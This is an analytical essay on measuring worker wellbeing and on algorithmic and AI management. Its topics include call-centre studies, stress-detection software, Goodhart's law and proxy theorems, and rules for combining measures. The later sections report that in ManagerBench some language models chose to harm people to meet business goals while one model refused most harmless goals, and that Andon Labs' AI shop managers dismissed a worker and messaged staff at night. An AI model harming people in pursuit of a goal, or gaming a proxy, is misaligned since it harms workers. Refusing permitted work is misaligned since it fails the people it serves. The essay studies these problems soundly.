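If happier agents sell more, an employer has a commercial reason to look after them. Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2019), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, tested for this link among the sales staff at British Telecom's 11 call centres. Once a week for six months, the researchers asked staff to choose one of five faces to show how happy they had felt that week. They then linked the answers to the company's records of each person's sales and working time.

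In a working-paper version, Bellet and colleagues report around 13% more sales in weeks when workers said they were happy. That comparison alone can't show that happiness causes sales, because a good week of sales may improve workers' moods, especially if they earn commission. To test whether it does, the researchers used the weather, a method that works only if weather changes workers' moods and doesn't affect sales in any other way.

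The 2019 paper used changes in the weather around each call centre to estimate how workers' mood affects sales. The published version, in *Management Science*, also accounts for how much of the weather workers could see from inside. In a University of Oxford article, Bellet explains that the varied architecture of BT's offices made it possible to isolate the effect of seeing the weather. If gloomy skies reduce sales by lowering workers' mood, sales should fall further in buildings where people can see the sky. A storm that delays everyone's journey to work would affect both kinds of building, so comparing them largely removes its effect.

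The method divides one effect by another:

effect of happiness on sales = **effect of visible weather on sales ÷ effect of visible weather on happiness**

If, hypothetically, visible gloom lowered happiness by 0.1 points and sales by 1%, the estimate would be 10% more sales for each point of happiness. This estimate is right only if seeing the weather affects sales through happiness alone. Daylight might also make people more alert, and the method would then attribute some of the effect of alertness to happiness.

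Bellet and colleagues found that happiness increased sales, mainly because agents turned more of their calls into sales. This is considerably better evidence than a correlation. However, the weekly happiness survey had a non-response rate of 63%, and people who ignore it may react differently from those who answer it.

Workers and employer both gain when happiness rises, but that isn't enough to show that happiness is a safe target. BT's agents reported their mood over a week, which doesn't measure how they judged the job as a whole, how exhausted they were or how much control they had.

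A profitable target also gives the employer a reason to raise the score in the cheapest way. Suppose a call centre can raise average happiness by 0.1 points either with a prize draw that costs £1,000 a month or with longer gaps between calls that cost £10,000 in staff time. If sales depend only on happiness, both options bring in the same extra revenue, so a manager who looks only at happiness and profit will choose the prize draw. But only the longer gaps give agents time to recover. The manager could also raise the score by recruiting cheerful people, getting rid of gloomy ones or, like some managers at Amazon, coaching staff on their answers.

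The weather evidence doesn't show which of these methods would work, because people may react differently to a sunny day and to a manager's attempt to cheer them up. The BT result gives employers a good reason to pay attention to mood, but a weak one to make it the only measure of wellbeing in the system's objective, since employers have no commercial interest in raising happiness once further gains cost more than they earn.

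### AI assistance, quits and harder calls

AI can also help agents with the conversation itself. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. The agents answered customers by text chat, and the assistant suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore.

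Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. Agents with the assistant quit less often, especially the newer ones.

Politer customers are a good reason to think the work became less stressful, but the drop in quits is weaker evidence. Many new agents leave because they can't yet do the job, and an assistant that supplies good answers removes that reason even if the work remains exhausting. Agents also resolved more problems per hour, which could mean shorter pauses between difficult customers. Other employers may be automating the same work, which would leave agents fewer places to go. The researchers didn't survey the agents about stress. They also couldn't compare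 the same person's quits before and after the assistant arrived, since people leave a job only once. The measured drop in quits therefore depends on how similar the agents with and without the assistant were.

Newer evidence from other workplaces is less encouraging. *S. Korea: Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions* (Lee, 2026) reports on research that found worse conditions and more emotional labour among Korean call-centre workers after AI was introduced. One worker said staff now spend an extra hour after their shifts. In Britain, Pannini and Benassi describe sentiment analysis as a considerable source of stress, partly because it affects pay. Neither source measured the same workers' stress before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

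The difference may lie in what the AI does. The assistant in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study helped people with conversations they were already having, whereas many chatbots take over the easy conversations. destinationCRM's *When AI Gets Smarter Agents Get Burnout*, a trade magazine column, argues that this leaves people with only the hardest and most emotional calls. The column offers more argument than data, but the mechanism is simple. Suppose an agent takes 60 calls a day, 6 of them hostile, and a chatbot then takes over half of all calls, none of them hostile. If the employer keeps all its staff, each agent takes 30 calls, still with 6 hostile ones. If it halves the staff, each agent still takes 60 calls, so call volume per agent would look unchanged on a dashboard, but 12 of those calls are hostile.

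### A minute's break when the software detects stress

Some vendors offer to detect an agent's stress and respond to it. Cisco, whose Webex software runs call centres, sells a feature it calls burnout detection. The feature builds a separate model for each agent from transcripts and call data, and needs at least 120 voice calls from the agent's last 30 active days before it can start. The model produces a score after every call, and when the score passes a threshold, the software offers the agent a one-minute break before the next call. It offers at most one of these breaks every 90 minutes and three per shift.

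The software infers how the agent feels. TechSpot, drawing on a report in American Banker, lists the inputs as customers' survey answers, their time in queues and automated menus, and how often they had called back. A Cisco executive added that agents' language changes under stress. Most of these inputs describe what the customer went through, so they may predict a difficult call better than they show how the agent felt about it. Smartwatch stress readings barely matched wearers' own reports, and there is no good reason to assume that call data does better until it has been tested in a similar way. Cisco calls its scores approximations and warns employers not to use them for appraisals, pay or employment decisions.

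Cisco also retrains each model every 15 days on the previous 30 days of data, to keep it accurate. If the model judges stress relative to the agent's recent behaviour, this retraining could hide a slow decline. After two months of overload, a strained voice and long calls would count as normal for that agent, and the software might offer fewer breaks. Whether this happens depends on a formula that Cisco keeps secret.

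The best-known trial took place at First Horizon, a bank in Memphis, where the break included a "Reset" from Thrive Global, Arianna Huffington's wellness company. The Reset was a short video with a breathing exercise, the agent's own photos and music they had chosen. According to TechSpot, burnout levels fell by 13% among 30 workers over nine weeks, and by 20% in a six-week trial with 160 agents and 14 supervisors.

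First Horizon never adopted the system. American Banker reported in March 2024 that the bank was rolling it out to all 3,000 of its call-centre staff, but after people on social media called the idea bleak, the bank told Gizmodo that it "never made a commitment nor plan to utilize this product at this time" (*Call Centers Introduce ‘Emotion Canceling’ AI as a ‘Mental Shield’ for Workers*). The trials may have worked and the publicity may have ended the project, but the bank's decision is not evidence that the trials worked.

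The numbers come from the bank and its suppliers, and it is hard to tell what they measured. TechSpot refers to burnout *levels*. *First Horizon Bank Receives Backlash for "Bleak" Tactic* (Mitchell, 2024) refers to burnout *cases* at the bank and cites Cisco as saying that stress *reports* fell by 13% to 15% at companies that tried the tool. An average level, a count of cases and a number of reports can change by different amounts. If "burnout" was Cisco's own score, the trials showed only that the software's estimate fell, and agents may have felt no better. None of the published accounts mentions a comparison group.

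Testing whether breaks help requires a comparison group, because the software offers breaks when scores are unusually high. Suppose an agent's score is two standard deviations above their average, and scores from one call to the next have a correlation of 0.5. The next score will on average be only one standard deviation above, even without a break. Comparing scores just before and just after a break will therefore show an improvement that the break didn't cause.

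The claims about speed are just as confusing. TechSpot reports a "fourfold improvement in handle times" (the time an agent spends on each call), which can't mean that calls took a quarter as long. Thrive Global's *Thrive for Webex Contact Center* also advertises a fourfold improvement in a time measure, at an unnamed financial services customer within 60 days. Yet Thrive Global's *Improve agent wellbeing and productivity* claims only a 3% improvement in average handle time. It also reports that 78% of agents say the Resets have made stress more manageable. That may be true, but agents who disliked the videos may have been less likely to answer, and Thrive Global benefits from a high figure because it sells the videos.

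These accounts include no mention of anyone reducing the agents' workload. Three one-minute breaks take up 0.6% of an eight-hour shift, and Cisco assures employers that they will lose no more than those three minutes. The workload could even increase. An agent who takes 80 five-minute calls spends 400 minutes talking. Making those calls 3% shorter would save 12 minutes, and the breaks would use three of them. Software that sends the next call as soon as the agent is free would fill the other nine with nearly two more calls. Employers can also switch the breaks off in "critical situations", when agents presumably need them most.

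Cisco also suggests larger changes, such as using the scores to adjust staffing, shifts and call routing. These would address the causes of stress, but they cost more than a minute's pause. Cisco's standard report for supervisors shows how many breaks each agent received, alongside their workload and performance. Because the software offers more breaks to people with higher scores, a supervisor can easily work out who seems to be struggling. An agent who worries about this has a reason to hide signs of stress, even though Cisco's rules forbid using the scores in appraisals.

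Software can offer breaks without guessing how workers feel. Intradiem, which makes software for managing call-centre staff, describes a financial company where the system offered agents a break, called a Reset, after a set number of consecutive calls. Agents can check that count, and using it avoids the kind of emotion inference that EU law restricts at work. Intradiem reports that 72% of the company's agents felt calmer at work. It also says that the wider programme of breaks and training didn't affect service levels or add operating costs, so the breaks probably fitted into quiet moments without changing the number of calls.

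SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company, took another approach in 2024 with software that makes angry customers sound calm. This at least acts on a source of stress instead of on the agent's reaction to it, but the software doesn't change customers' words, so agents still hear any insults.

An employer could find out which approach works by randomly assigning agents to get a one-minute video, a plain one-minute break, a lighter load of calls or no change. Agents would report their stress to someone outside the company, and the employer would count the calls each agent took. If the plain break did as well as the video, the photos and music would be unnecessary. If only the lighter load reduced exhaustion, the employer would have to decide whether to pay for it.

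## Optimising one measure, and rules for combining several

An employer that pays for lighter workloads still has to tell its software how to use the extra time. The simplest instruction is to raise one wellbeing measure, such as the satisfaction score, as far as possible. But a measure that tracks wellbeing fairly well when managers only monitor it usually becomes less accurate once software tries to maximise it, a tendency called Goodhart's law. Using several measures reduces the problem, though how much depends on the rule that combines them.

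### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), cited in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), identified four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: luck, extreme cases, broken causal links and gaming. All four can affect a measure of wellbeing at work.

The highest score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose an employer tries 20 schedules, each on a team of 25 workers, and adopts the one with the highest average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, a team's average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2. If all the schedules are equally good, the chosen schedule's score will on average be 0.37 points too high. With 100 schedules it would be 0.50 points too high, and software can try far more schedules than a human manager can. The employer can get an unbiased estimate by testing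 the chosen schedule again on other teams.

A relationship that holds within the usual range can fail at the extremes. Workers who do four ten-hour shifts a week may be happier than those who do five eight-hour shifts, and no more tired. A program that extends this trend would recommend three shifts of more than 13 hours, even though nobody in its data has worked a shift that long. Amazon's Project Soteria had the same weakness when its model recommended a sevenfold increase in unpaid time off.

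A proxy can also fail because it was a sign of wellbeing and not a cause of it. Contented workers may be more willing to take extra shifts, so the number of extra shifts they accept could predict satisfaction quite well. If the system then offers a bonus for extra shifts, that number will rise because more people want the money, mostly without liking the job any better.

Gaming requires someone with a reason to raise the score, like the Amazon managers who coach staff on their survey answers. Software that learns by trial and error can do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose workers rate their satisfaction at 4.1 on the day after a rest day and at 3.7 on other days. If one answer in five comes after a rest day, the average is 3.78. A system that controls when the survey goes out can raise the average to 4.1 by asking only after rest days, which is easier than changing anyone's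 work.

More data reduces the effect of luck on satisfaction scores, but it won't stop a manager from coaching workers on their answers. Even a perfectly accurate, honest measure of satisfaction leaves out health and autonomy, the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse.

### Nine units of slack

Consider a scheduler with 9 units of slack, meaning staff time beyond what the day's orders need. It can spend them on satisfaction (*s*), for example by giving people popular shifts, on health (*h*), through longer rest, or on autonomy (*a*), by letting people set their own hours. Workers' true welfare is

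**W = √s + √h + √a**, where **s + h + a ≤ 9**

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of the same measure adds less to welfare than the one before. The first unit of satisfaction adds 1, while the ninth adds only 0.17. The best plan therefore splits the slack equally, which gives welfare of 3 × √3 = 5.20. If the objective includes only satisfaction and health (√s + √h), the scheduler gives them 4.5 units each and welfare is 4.24. If the objective is satisfaction alone, welfare is 3.00.

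The decline doesn't start immediately. Suppose the employer has been neglecting satisfaction, and the scheduler gradually moves slack towards it.

| Satisfaction | Health | Autonomy | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.06 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.65 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

A short pilot could make a bad objective look good. An employer who checked after the first step would find that satisfaction and welfare had both improved, and might reasonably continue. After that, satisfaction keeps rising by 2 units at every step but welfare falls, and about three quarters of the total loss comes in the last step.

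Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and is better off when any of them increases. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. A machine receives a proxy objective that covers only *J* of the *L* attributes, and it keeps increasing the proxy until the resources allow no more. If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum.

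The proof is by contradiction. Suppose autonomy is missing from the objective but settles above its minimum. The machine could then reduce autonomy slightly and use the freed resources to raise satisfaction, which is in the objective. That would increase the objective, so the machine can't already have maximised it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the minimum value of an omitted attribute may be tolerable, and their second theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. Roughly, if every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising the proxy eventually pushes welfare below any given level. They illustrate this with a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing. Whichever two of the four go into the objective,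 the designer eventually ends up worse off than at the start.

In the slack example the damage stops at 3.00, because no measure can go below zero. In real workplaces, the minimum is worse for some measures than for others. For autonomy it is having no choices, and for health it is death. Leaving health out of an objective is therefore riskier than leaving out autonomy, unless something else protects health.

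How far the theorem applies also depends on whether the attributes compete. Longer breaks, for example, may improve both satisfaction and health. Suppose each unit spent on satisfaction also adds half a unit of health. A scheduler that aims only for satisfaction then produces a welfare of 5.12 out of a possible 5.94, a loss of 14%, compared with 42% in the original example. Autonomy still ends at zero, but the employer gets most of the possible benefit. The theorem also assumes that the machine reaches the maximum, and plenty of scheduling software doesn't.

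One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the machine to change any attribute outside its proxy objective, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. A scheduler, for example, would not be allowed to let workers' health or autonomy fall below current levels. This requires someone to know which attributes matter and be able to measure them all.

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective, so that at each step the machine aims for the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. With 1 unit of satisfaction and 4 each of health and autonomy, a little more satisfaction is worth twice as much as a little more of either of the others, so the scheduler should start by raising satisfaction. At 3 units each, a little more of any of them is worth the same, and the employer should stop the scheduler. This works only if the machine reduces the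 omitted attributes no more than its gains require. Without that assumption, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the machine off at once.

Combining the remedies works better still. The machine trades off only the most and least valuable attributes, keeping the rest unchanged, and then a person picks a new pair. Starting from 1, 4 and 4, it would first even out satisfaction and health at 2.5 each, then trade off autonomy against one of them, and repeated steps would approach the equal split. But the person choosing the pairs needs up-to-date measures of every attribute. Software can rewrite a rota every night, while injury records take months or years to show a change.

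### A good correlation isn't enough

Even if satisfaction tracks the other measures well in an employer's own data, that offers limited protection when a system optimises satisfaction. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains why. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under a base policy, meaning the way people already behave. A system is "reward hacking" if it optimises such a proxy and achieves less of the true goal than the base policy did. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes under typical human driving, yet a policy that optimised speed did worse than human drivers on the true goal.

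The slack example can show the same thing. Suppose human managers have been giving some teams 3 units of slack, others 6 and others 9, always split equally. Satisfaction is then 1, 2 or 3, and welfare is 3.00, 4.24 or 5.20. Although the correlation between them is 0.997, a scheduler that maximises satisfaction with 9 units produces a welfare of only 3.00, which the managers achieved with 3 units. The correlation arose because the managers always improved everything together, which the scheduler doesn't do.

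This definition suggests that an employer should test the software by comparing its rotas with managers' earlier ones on all the measures, instead of asking whether the target has gone up. It also suggests caution about schedules that no manager would have written, since the old correlation gives no evidence about them.

Small errors in an objective can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that reward a means as well as the end it serves. In its main example, an agent earns a large reward for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in a position to reach the goal, the policy with the highest average score stays in that position permanently.

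Days of leave in reserve are useful because workers can take them later. Suppose a scheduler earns 1 point for each day off a worker takes, and 0.05 points a week for each day the worker has in reserve. An unused day earns as much as a day off after 20 weeks, and 2.6 points after a year, so the scheduler would score best by finding reasons to refuse leave. Autonomy raises a similar question. It may be good in itself, or good mainly because it lets workers avoid strain, and designers who reward it have to take a position on which.

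### Rules for combining measures

If one measure isn't enough, the scheduler needs a rule for using several. The table applies six rules to the 9 units of slack, where *w* is a weight and *f* is a floor.

| Rule | Formula | Units of s, h, a | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w₁s + w₂h + w₃a | 9, 0, 0 if w₁ is largest | 3.00 |
| Floors | Maximise s, with h ≥ f and a ≥ f | 7, 1, 1 (f = 1) or 5, 2, 2 (f = 2) | 4.65 or 5.06 |
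| Strict priority | Maximise h, then s among ties, then a | 0, 9, 0 | 3.00 |
| Product | Maximise s × h × a | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 |
| Worst-off measure | Maximise the smallest of s, h and a | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 |
| Undominated set | Keep each split that no other split beats on one measure while matching it on the rest | Any split that uses all 9 units | 3.00 to 5.20 |

The weighted sum does badly even though it includes all three measures. If satisfaction has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, moving a unit of slack from health to satisfaction always raises the score by 0.1, and the same is true of the third measure, so the scheduler gives every unit to satisfaction. With equal weights, every split that uses all the slack scores the same, and the scheduler may pick any of them. The sum's linear form causes more of the problem than the weights do. If the employer applies weights of 0.5, 0.3 and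 0.2 to the square roots of the measures, the scheduler divides the slack into about 5.9, 2.1 and 0.9 units, and welfare is 4.87. An employer who wants to use weights should also specify how quickly the benefit of each measure diminishes as it rises.

Floors work well here if someone sets them sensibly. Floors of 3 for health and autonomy would give the full 5.20, but floors of 4 would leave only one unit for satisfaction and give 5.00. The scheduler will also keep both measures exactly at their floors.

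If health has strict priority, the measures below it almost never affect decisions, because there is nearly always some way to make work slightly safer. Strict priority for health still seems attractive, because few people would openly trade injuries for satisfaction. The employer can keep health first without neglecting the other measures by setting a target for each measure, after which the system moves on to the next. If health comes first with a target of 4 units, and satisfaction second with the same target, autonomy gets the remaining unit and welfare is 5.00.

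Maximising the product or the worst-off measure scores 5.20 partly because the example treats all three measures alike. Suppose instead that health counts double, so welfare is √s + 2√h + √a. The best plan now gives 6 units to health and scores 7.35. The product and worst-off rules still split the slack equally and score 6.93. Maximising health with a floor of 2 on each of the other measures scores 7.30, so floors can beat the product when the employer knows which measure matters most.

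The rules also need different things from the scales:

- A **weighted sum** needs an exchange rate between measures, such as how many points of satisfaction are worth one fewer injury. If the employer switches satisfaction from a 10-point scale to a 100-point one and forgets to adjust the weight, satisfaction counts ten times as much.
- **Floors** don't need an exchange rate, but someone has to know what an acceptable level of each measure is.
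- **Strict priority** needs only an order of importance.
- A **product** doesn't depend on the units, because multiplying one score by ten multiplies every option's total by ten. But it does depend on where zero is. If the satisfaction scale starts 3 points higher, so that the scheduler maximises (s + 3) × h × a, it picks 1, 4 and 4 units and welfare falls to 5.00. Many surveys run from 1 to 5 for no deeper reason than habit.
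- The **worst-off measure** rule needs levels that are comparable across measures, so that 3 for health is as good as 3 for autonomy. If satisfaction scores are ten times as large, satisfaction never looks like the worst measure until it has almost nothing, and welfare falls to 4.80.
- An **undominated set** needs no comparison between the scales, and leaves the choice to people.

That last rule is safe but leaves much of the decision to people. In whole units, there are 220 ways to use up to 9 units of slack, and the rule eliminates the 165 that leave some unused. People must still choose among the other 55, including the one that puts everything into satisfaction. Who those people should be, and who should set the weights and floors under the other rules, is a separate question.

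### Weights from workers' choices

An employer can estimate the weights from people's choices between hypothetical situations, using a method that the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues published in 2014. Each situation offers more of some aspects of wellbeing and less of others. A statistical model then finds the weights that best predict the choices. If workers are on average indifferent between one more point of satisfaction and two more points of autonomy, satisfaction gets twice the weight.

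It is better to have people choose what to give up than to ask them how important health is on a scale from 1 to 10, since nearly everyone will say it is very important. Their choices also determine how many points on one scale are worth a point on another, which a weighted sum needs.

However, the weights only describe small changes from workers' current conditions, and a scheduler can make large ones. Suppose workers have 1 unit of satisfaction and 4 each of health and autonomy. If they understand their own welfare, they would give satisfaction twice the weight of each of the others. Those weights are correct for small changes, but a scheduler that maximises a plain weighted sum would use them to put all 9 units into satisfaction, lowering welfare from 5.00 to 3.00. With 3 units of each, the same workers would weight all three equally. The employer would need to repeat the survey as conditions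 change and limit how far the scheduler can move between surveys, similar to the remedy of regularly updating the objective.

Workers may also misjudge harms that develop slowly, such as back damage. Once they know the survey sets the weights, they have a reason to exaggerate.

### When workers want opposite things

Any of these rules can also combine scores across workers, but an average can then hide a conflict between them. Suppose five workers prefer to start at 6 a.m. and five at 2 p.m. Each gives their preferred start a score of 5, the other group's a 1 and a 10 a.m. start a 2. The average of their preferred times is 10 a.m., which hardly suits anyone.

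If all ten must start together, the average rating is 3 for the early start, 3 for the late one and 2 for 10 o'clock. A system that maximises either the average or the product of the ratings will choose the early or late start, which half the staff rate 1. A system that maximises the lowest individual rating will choose 10 o'clock, which everyone rates 2. If the work allows two start times, giving everyone their choice raises all the ratings to 5, but a system given only the average preference can't find this solution.

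Averaging weights from stated choices can hide the same kind of conflict. If half the staff care mainly about choosing their hours and the other half about a predictable rota, the average weights won't match anyone's priorities.

### A scheduler with wellbeing in its objective

Most managing systems leave wellbeing out of the objective, but researchers have built one for financial analysts that includes it. Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, designed it for a large asset manager whose analysts check trading data for errors. Each analyst's allocation gets three scores:

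- the probability that the analyst finishes the tasks in the time available, with urgent tasks counting most
- the average chance that a task concerns a real error and not a false alarm, because the researchers assume that false alarms are unrewarding
- how much the analyst likes those types of task, from a short survey adjusted for people who rate everything high or low

The system multiplies the three scores for each analyst and then multiplies the results for all the analysts:

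**U = product over all analysts of (completion × reward × preference)**

A single score near zero makes the total low, so the system can't get a high total by overloading its fastest analyst. It searches for a good allocation with a genetic algorithm, which starts with 500 random allocations and combines and alters the best ones over 50 rounds.

For privacy reasons, the published tests use simulated data based on typical conditions at the company. In the main test, the system divided 65 tasks among 10 analysts. Duckworth and colleagues compared it with two simulated managers, one who gives each task to the fastest analyst until that person is overloaded, and one who gives everyone about the same number of tasks. The whole team was at least ten million times more likely to finish with the system. It also narrowed the gap between the analysts with the best and worst allocations.

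The first figure is the product of ten probabilities, so a ten-million-fold improvement means that each analyst's chance of finishing rose only about fivefold on average. The simulated managers also allocate work less sensibly than a real manager, who would notice that one analyst had three six-hour tasks. The gap between analysts is an imperfect measure of fairness, since a system can narrow it by giving the best-off analyst a worse allocation.

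The test measured wellbeing only by the scores that the system was optimising. Nobody asked the analysts whether the new allocations were more satisfying or less stressful. Some of the scores are doubtful even as proxies. The paper describes the preference score as time-weighted, but its formula counts every task equally, so an analyst who spends half an hour on a task they like and six hours on one they hate would get a middling score.

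Duckworth and colleagues choose the product partly because it avoids comparing one analyst's scale with another's. They base this on the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory whose result doesn't change when someone's scale is stretched or shifted. That rule multiplies together people's gains over what each would get if bargaining failed. The analysts' formula has no such baseline, so shifting a scale can change the allocation, although stretching it doesn't.

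Multiplying the scores also lets the employer trade wellbeing for output. A completion score of 0.9 with a satisfaction score of 0.4 counts the same as 0.6 for both. In the tests, the workload exceeded the available hours by 1% to 10%, so the system shares out an overload that it can't remove. It warns the manager when the overload is severe, and the manager can change any allocation before the analysts see it. Despite these weaknesses, the work shows that adding preferences to the objective is technically easy and, at least in simulation, doesn't have to reduce output much. Two authors work for OnCorps, which supplies software of this kind, so an independent trial with real analysts would be useful.

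### Language models as managers

A scheduler follows its formula exactly. Employers can now also give a language model a goal in plain words and let it manage, but then nobody writes down how it should weigh that goal against people's wellbeing. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests how models weigh the two. In each scenario, the model runs an operation, such as a farm that has to increase its yield, and must choose between an option that meets the goal but harms people, for example by causing minor injuries among farm workers, and one that harms nobody but misses the goal.

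The scenarios put pressure on the model by describing the harm as statistically small and hard to trace, and by mentioning that competitors already do the same. They may also include a threat to shut the model down if it fails. The harms include injuries, temporary illness, anxiety, depression and job loss. In a control set, the harm affects only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager should pursue the goal. The main test has 1,428 scenarios with harm to people and 1,012 controls.

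The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is low if either one is low. The last column gives the ordinary average for comparison.

| Model | Avoids harming people | Pursues the goal when only objects suffer | Combined score | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13 | 53 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 34 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 | 71 |
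| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 44% | 59 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 | 54 |

The ranking depends on the rule for combining the two percentages. Gemini has the best combined score and GPT-4o has the best average. An employer who required a model to avoid harm at least 90% of the time would have to pick Claude Sonnet 4, which has the second-lowest combined score. That employer might be right, because a model that injures workers in nearly half the scenarios shouldn't manage people, even if a model that refuses to scratch a desk costs the employer money.

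When Simhi and colleagues asked the models directly how harmful the options were, the answers agreed with human judgements. So the models often chose options they could identify as harmful. Giving a managing system better information about workers' health may not help much if its instructions mention only output. The wording of those instructions also matters, because a sentence stressing the importance of the goal reduced some models' safety scores by more than ten percentage points.

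The models also differed in how they weighed harm against business benefit. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly responded to the size of the benefit, so they treated harm almost like a constraint. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models were more likely to cause harm when the benefit was larger, which is closer to a weighted sum. All the models were less likely to cause harm when it affected 15% of people instead of 5%.

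These results come from written scenarios with only two options, and a real manager would look for a third. The models may also have recognised the scenarios as tests, and the scoring counted refusing to choose as a failure. People rated the scenarios as fairly realistic, giving 4.0 out of 5 to those in which people could be harmed. But all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about the models employers can use now.

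### Two shops with AI managers

In 2026 the startup Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of two real businesses with human staff. One agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

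In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. It made the recommendation after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human before.

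Accounts of the case differ. The Star describes Luna as routinely forgiving the lateness, while The Next Web reports months of warnings and extra training. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) identifies the manager as Claude, Anthropic's language model, but The Next Web names the version as Sonnet 4.6 and The Star as Opus 4.8. The accounts agree that the manager was prompted, so the case is weak evidence that an AI manager would dismiss someone on its own initiative.

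Nothing in the case suggests that pursuing profit made Luna harsh. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. When the company replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same conclusion and weaker ones hesitated more. Petersson worries about later versions, because "the models are increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals".

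The second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm using Google's Gemini. Its instructions were to make the café profitable, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). A screen in the café shows revenue and finances in real time (Gulf News, *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations*).

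In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, Grzelczak, one of Mona's baristas, calls the salary good but complains that Mona messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases himself. Mona would look like a good employer in a survey about pay but not in one about rest. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the company would have stepped in if the salary had been too low, so there was a rough minimum for pay but apparently none for rest.

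That fits the theorem, in which attributes missing from the objective suffer, but limited memory is a simpler explanation and at least as likely. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff, which Hanna Petersson blames on the limited amount of text the model can process at once. An agent that loses track of its own orders will probably lose track of holiday requests too, whatever its objective. A reliable store of leave requests might solve that problem, and a rule against messages outside working hours would stop Mona from messaging the barista at night.

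Both businesses have safeguards that an ordinary employer might not copy. The San Francisco staff formally work for Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, according to Fortune (2026). The agents are also bad at maximising their single objective. Luna's shop had not made a profit by August. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often cost as much as the café took in. The theorem is about machines that succeed in maximising their objective, so neither business is a good test of it.

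## The case for satisfaction, for health, for autonomy, and for no wellbeing target

An employer can pick a sensible rule for combining wellbeing measures and still apply it to the wrong measures. Choosing the measures means taking a position on what makes a worker's life go well and how much of that is the employer's business.

An invented case helps to compare the positions. A warehouse picker works four ten-hour shifts a week and asks the scheduling software for a fifth. She rates her job satisfaction at 9 out of 10, but her reported back pain has risen from 2 out of 10 to 5 over three months. If she picks at the average speed of Amazon's robotic sites in August 2021, a fifth shift would increase the items she picks each week from about 9,600 to about 12,000. The example assumes that picking causes the pain, but in a real case someone would have to establish that.

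### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The table matches each group with the measures that seem to fit it best.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Measures that fit | A standard objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | More pleasure than pain | Reports of feelings during the day, including stress | A life of pleasant illusions would count as a good one |
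| Desire theory | Getting what one wants | Workers' choices, and their satisfaction | People can want things that do them no good |
| Objective list theory | Having certain goods, such as friendship or knowledge | Health and autonomy, each measured separately | Someone else decides what is good for you |

Desire theory became dominant partly because economists can observe choices more easily than feelings. Scheduling software has the same advantage, since it records every shift a worker asks for. But the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an addict who wakes every morning with a strong craving for a drug that gives no pleasure but is always available for free. If wellbeing were just the number of desires a person satisfies, the addict would have high wellbeing.

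Some desire theorists therefore count only what people would want if they were fully informed. On that version, whether the shift is good for the picker depends partly on whether she would still ask for it if she knew what her back would be like in five years.

Agreeing on a theory wouldn't settle the choice of measure either. A hedonist might aim for fewer injuries, because injuries can hurt for years. In *What to expect when you are theorising well-being?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova compares general theories to toolboxes. They supply useful concepts, but nobody can deduce which questionnaire to use from them.

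### Satisfaction and low expectations

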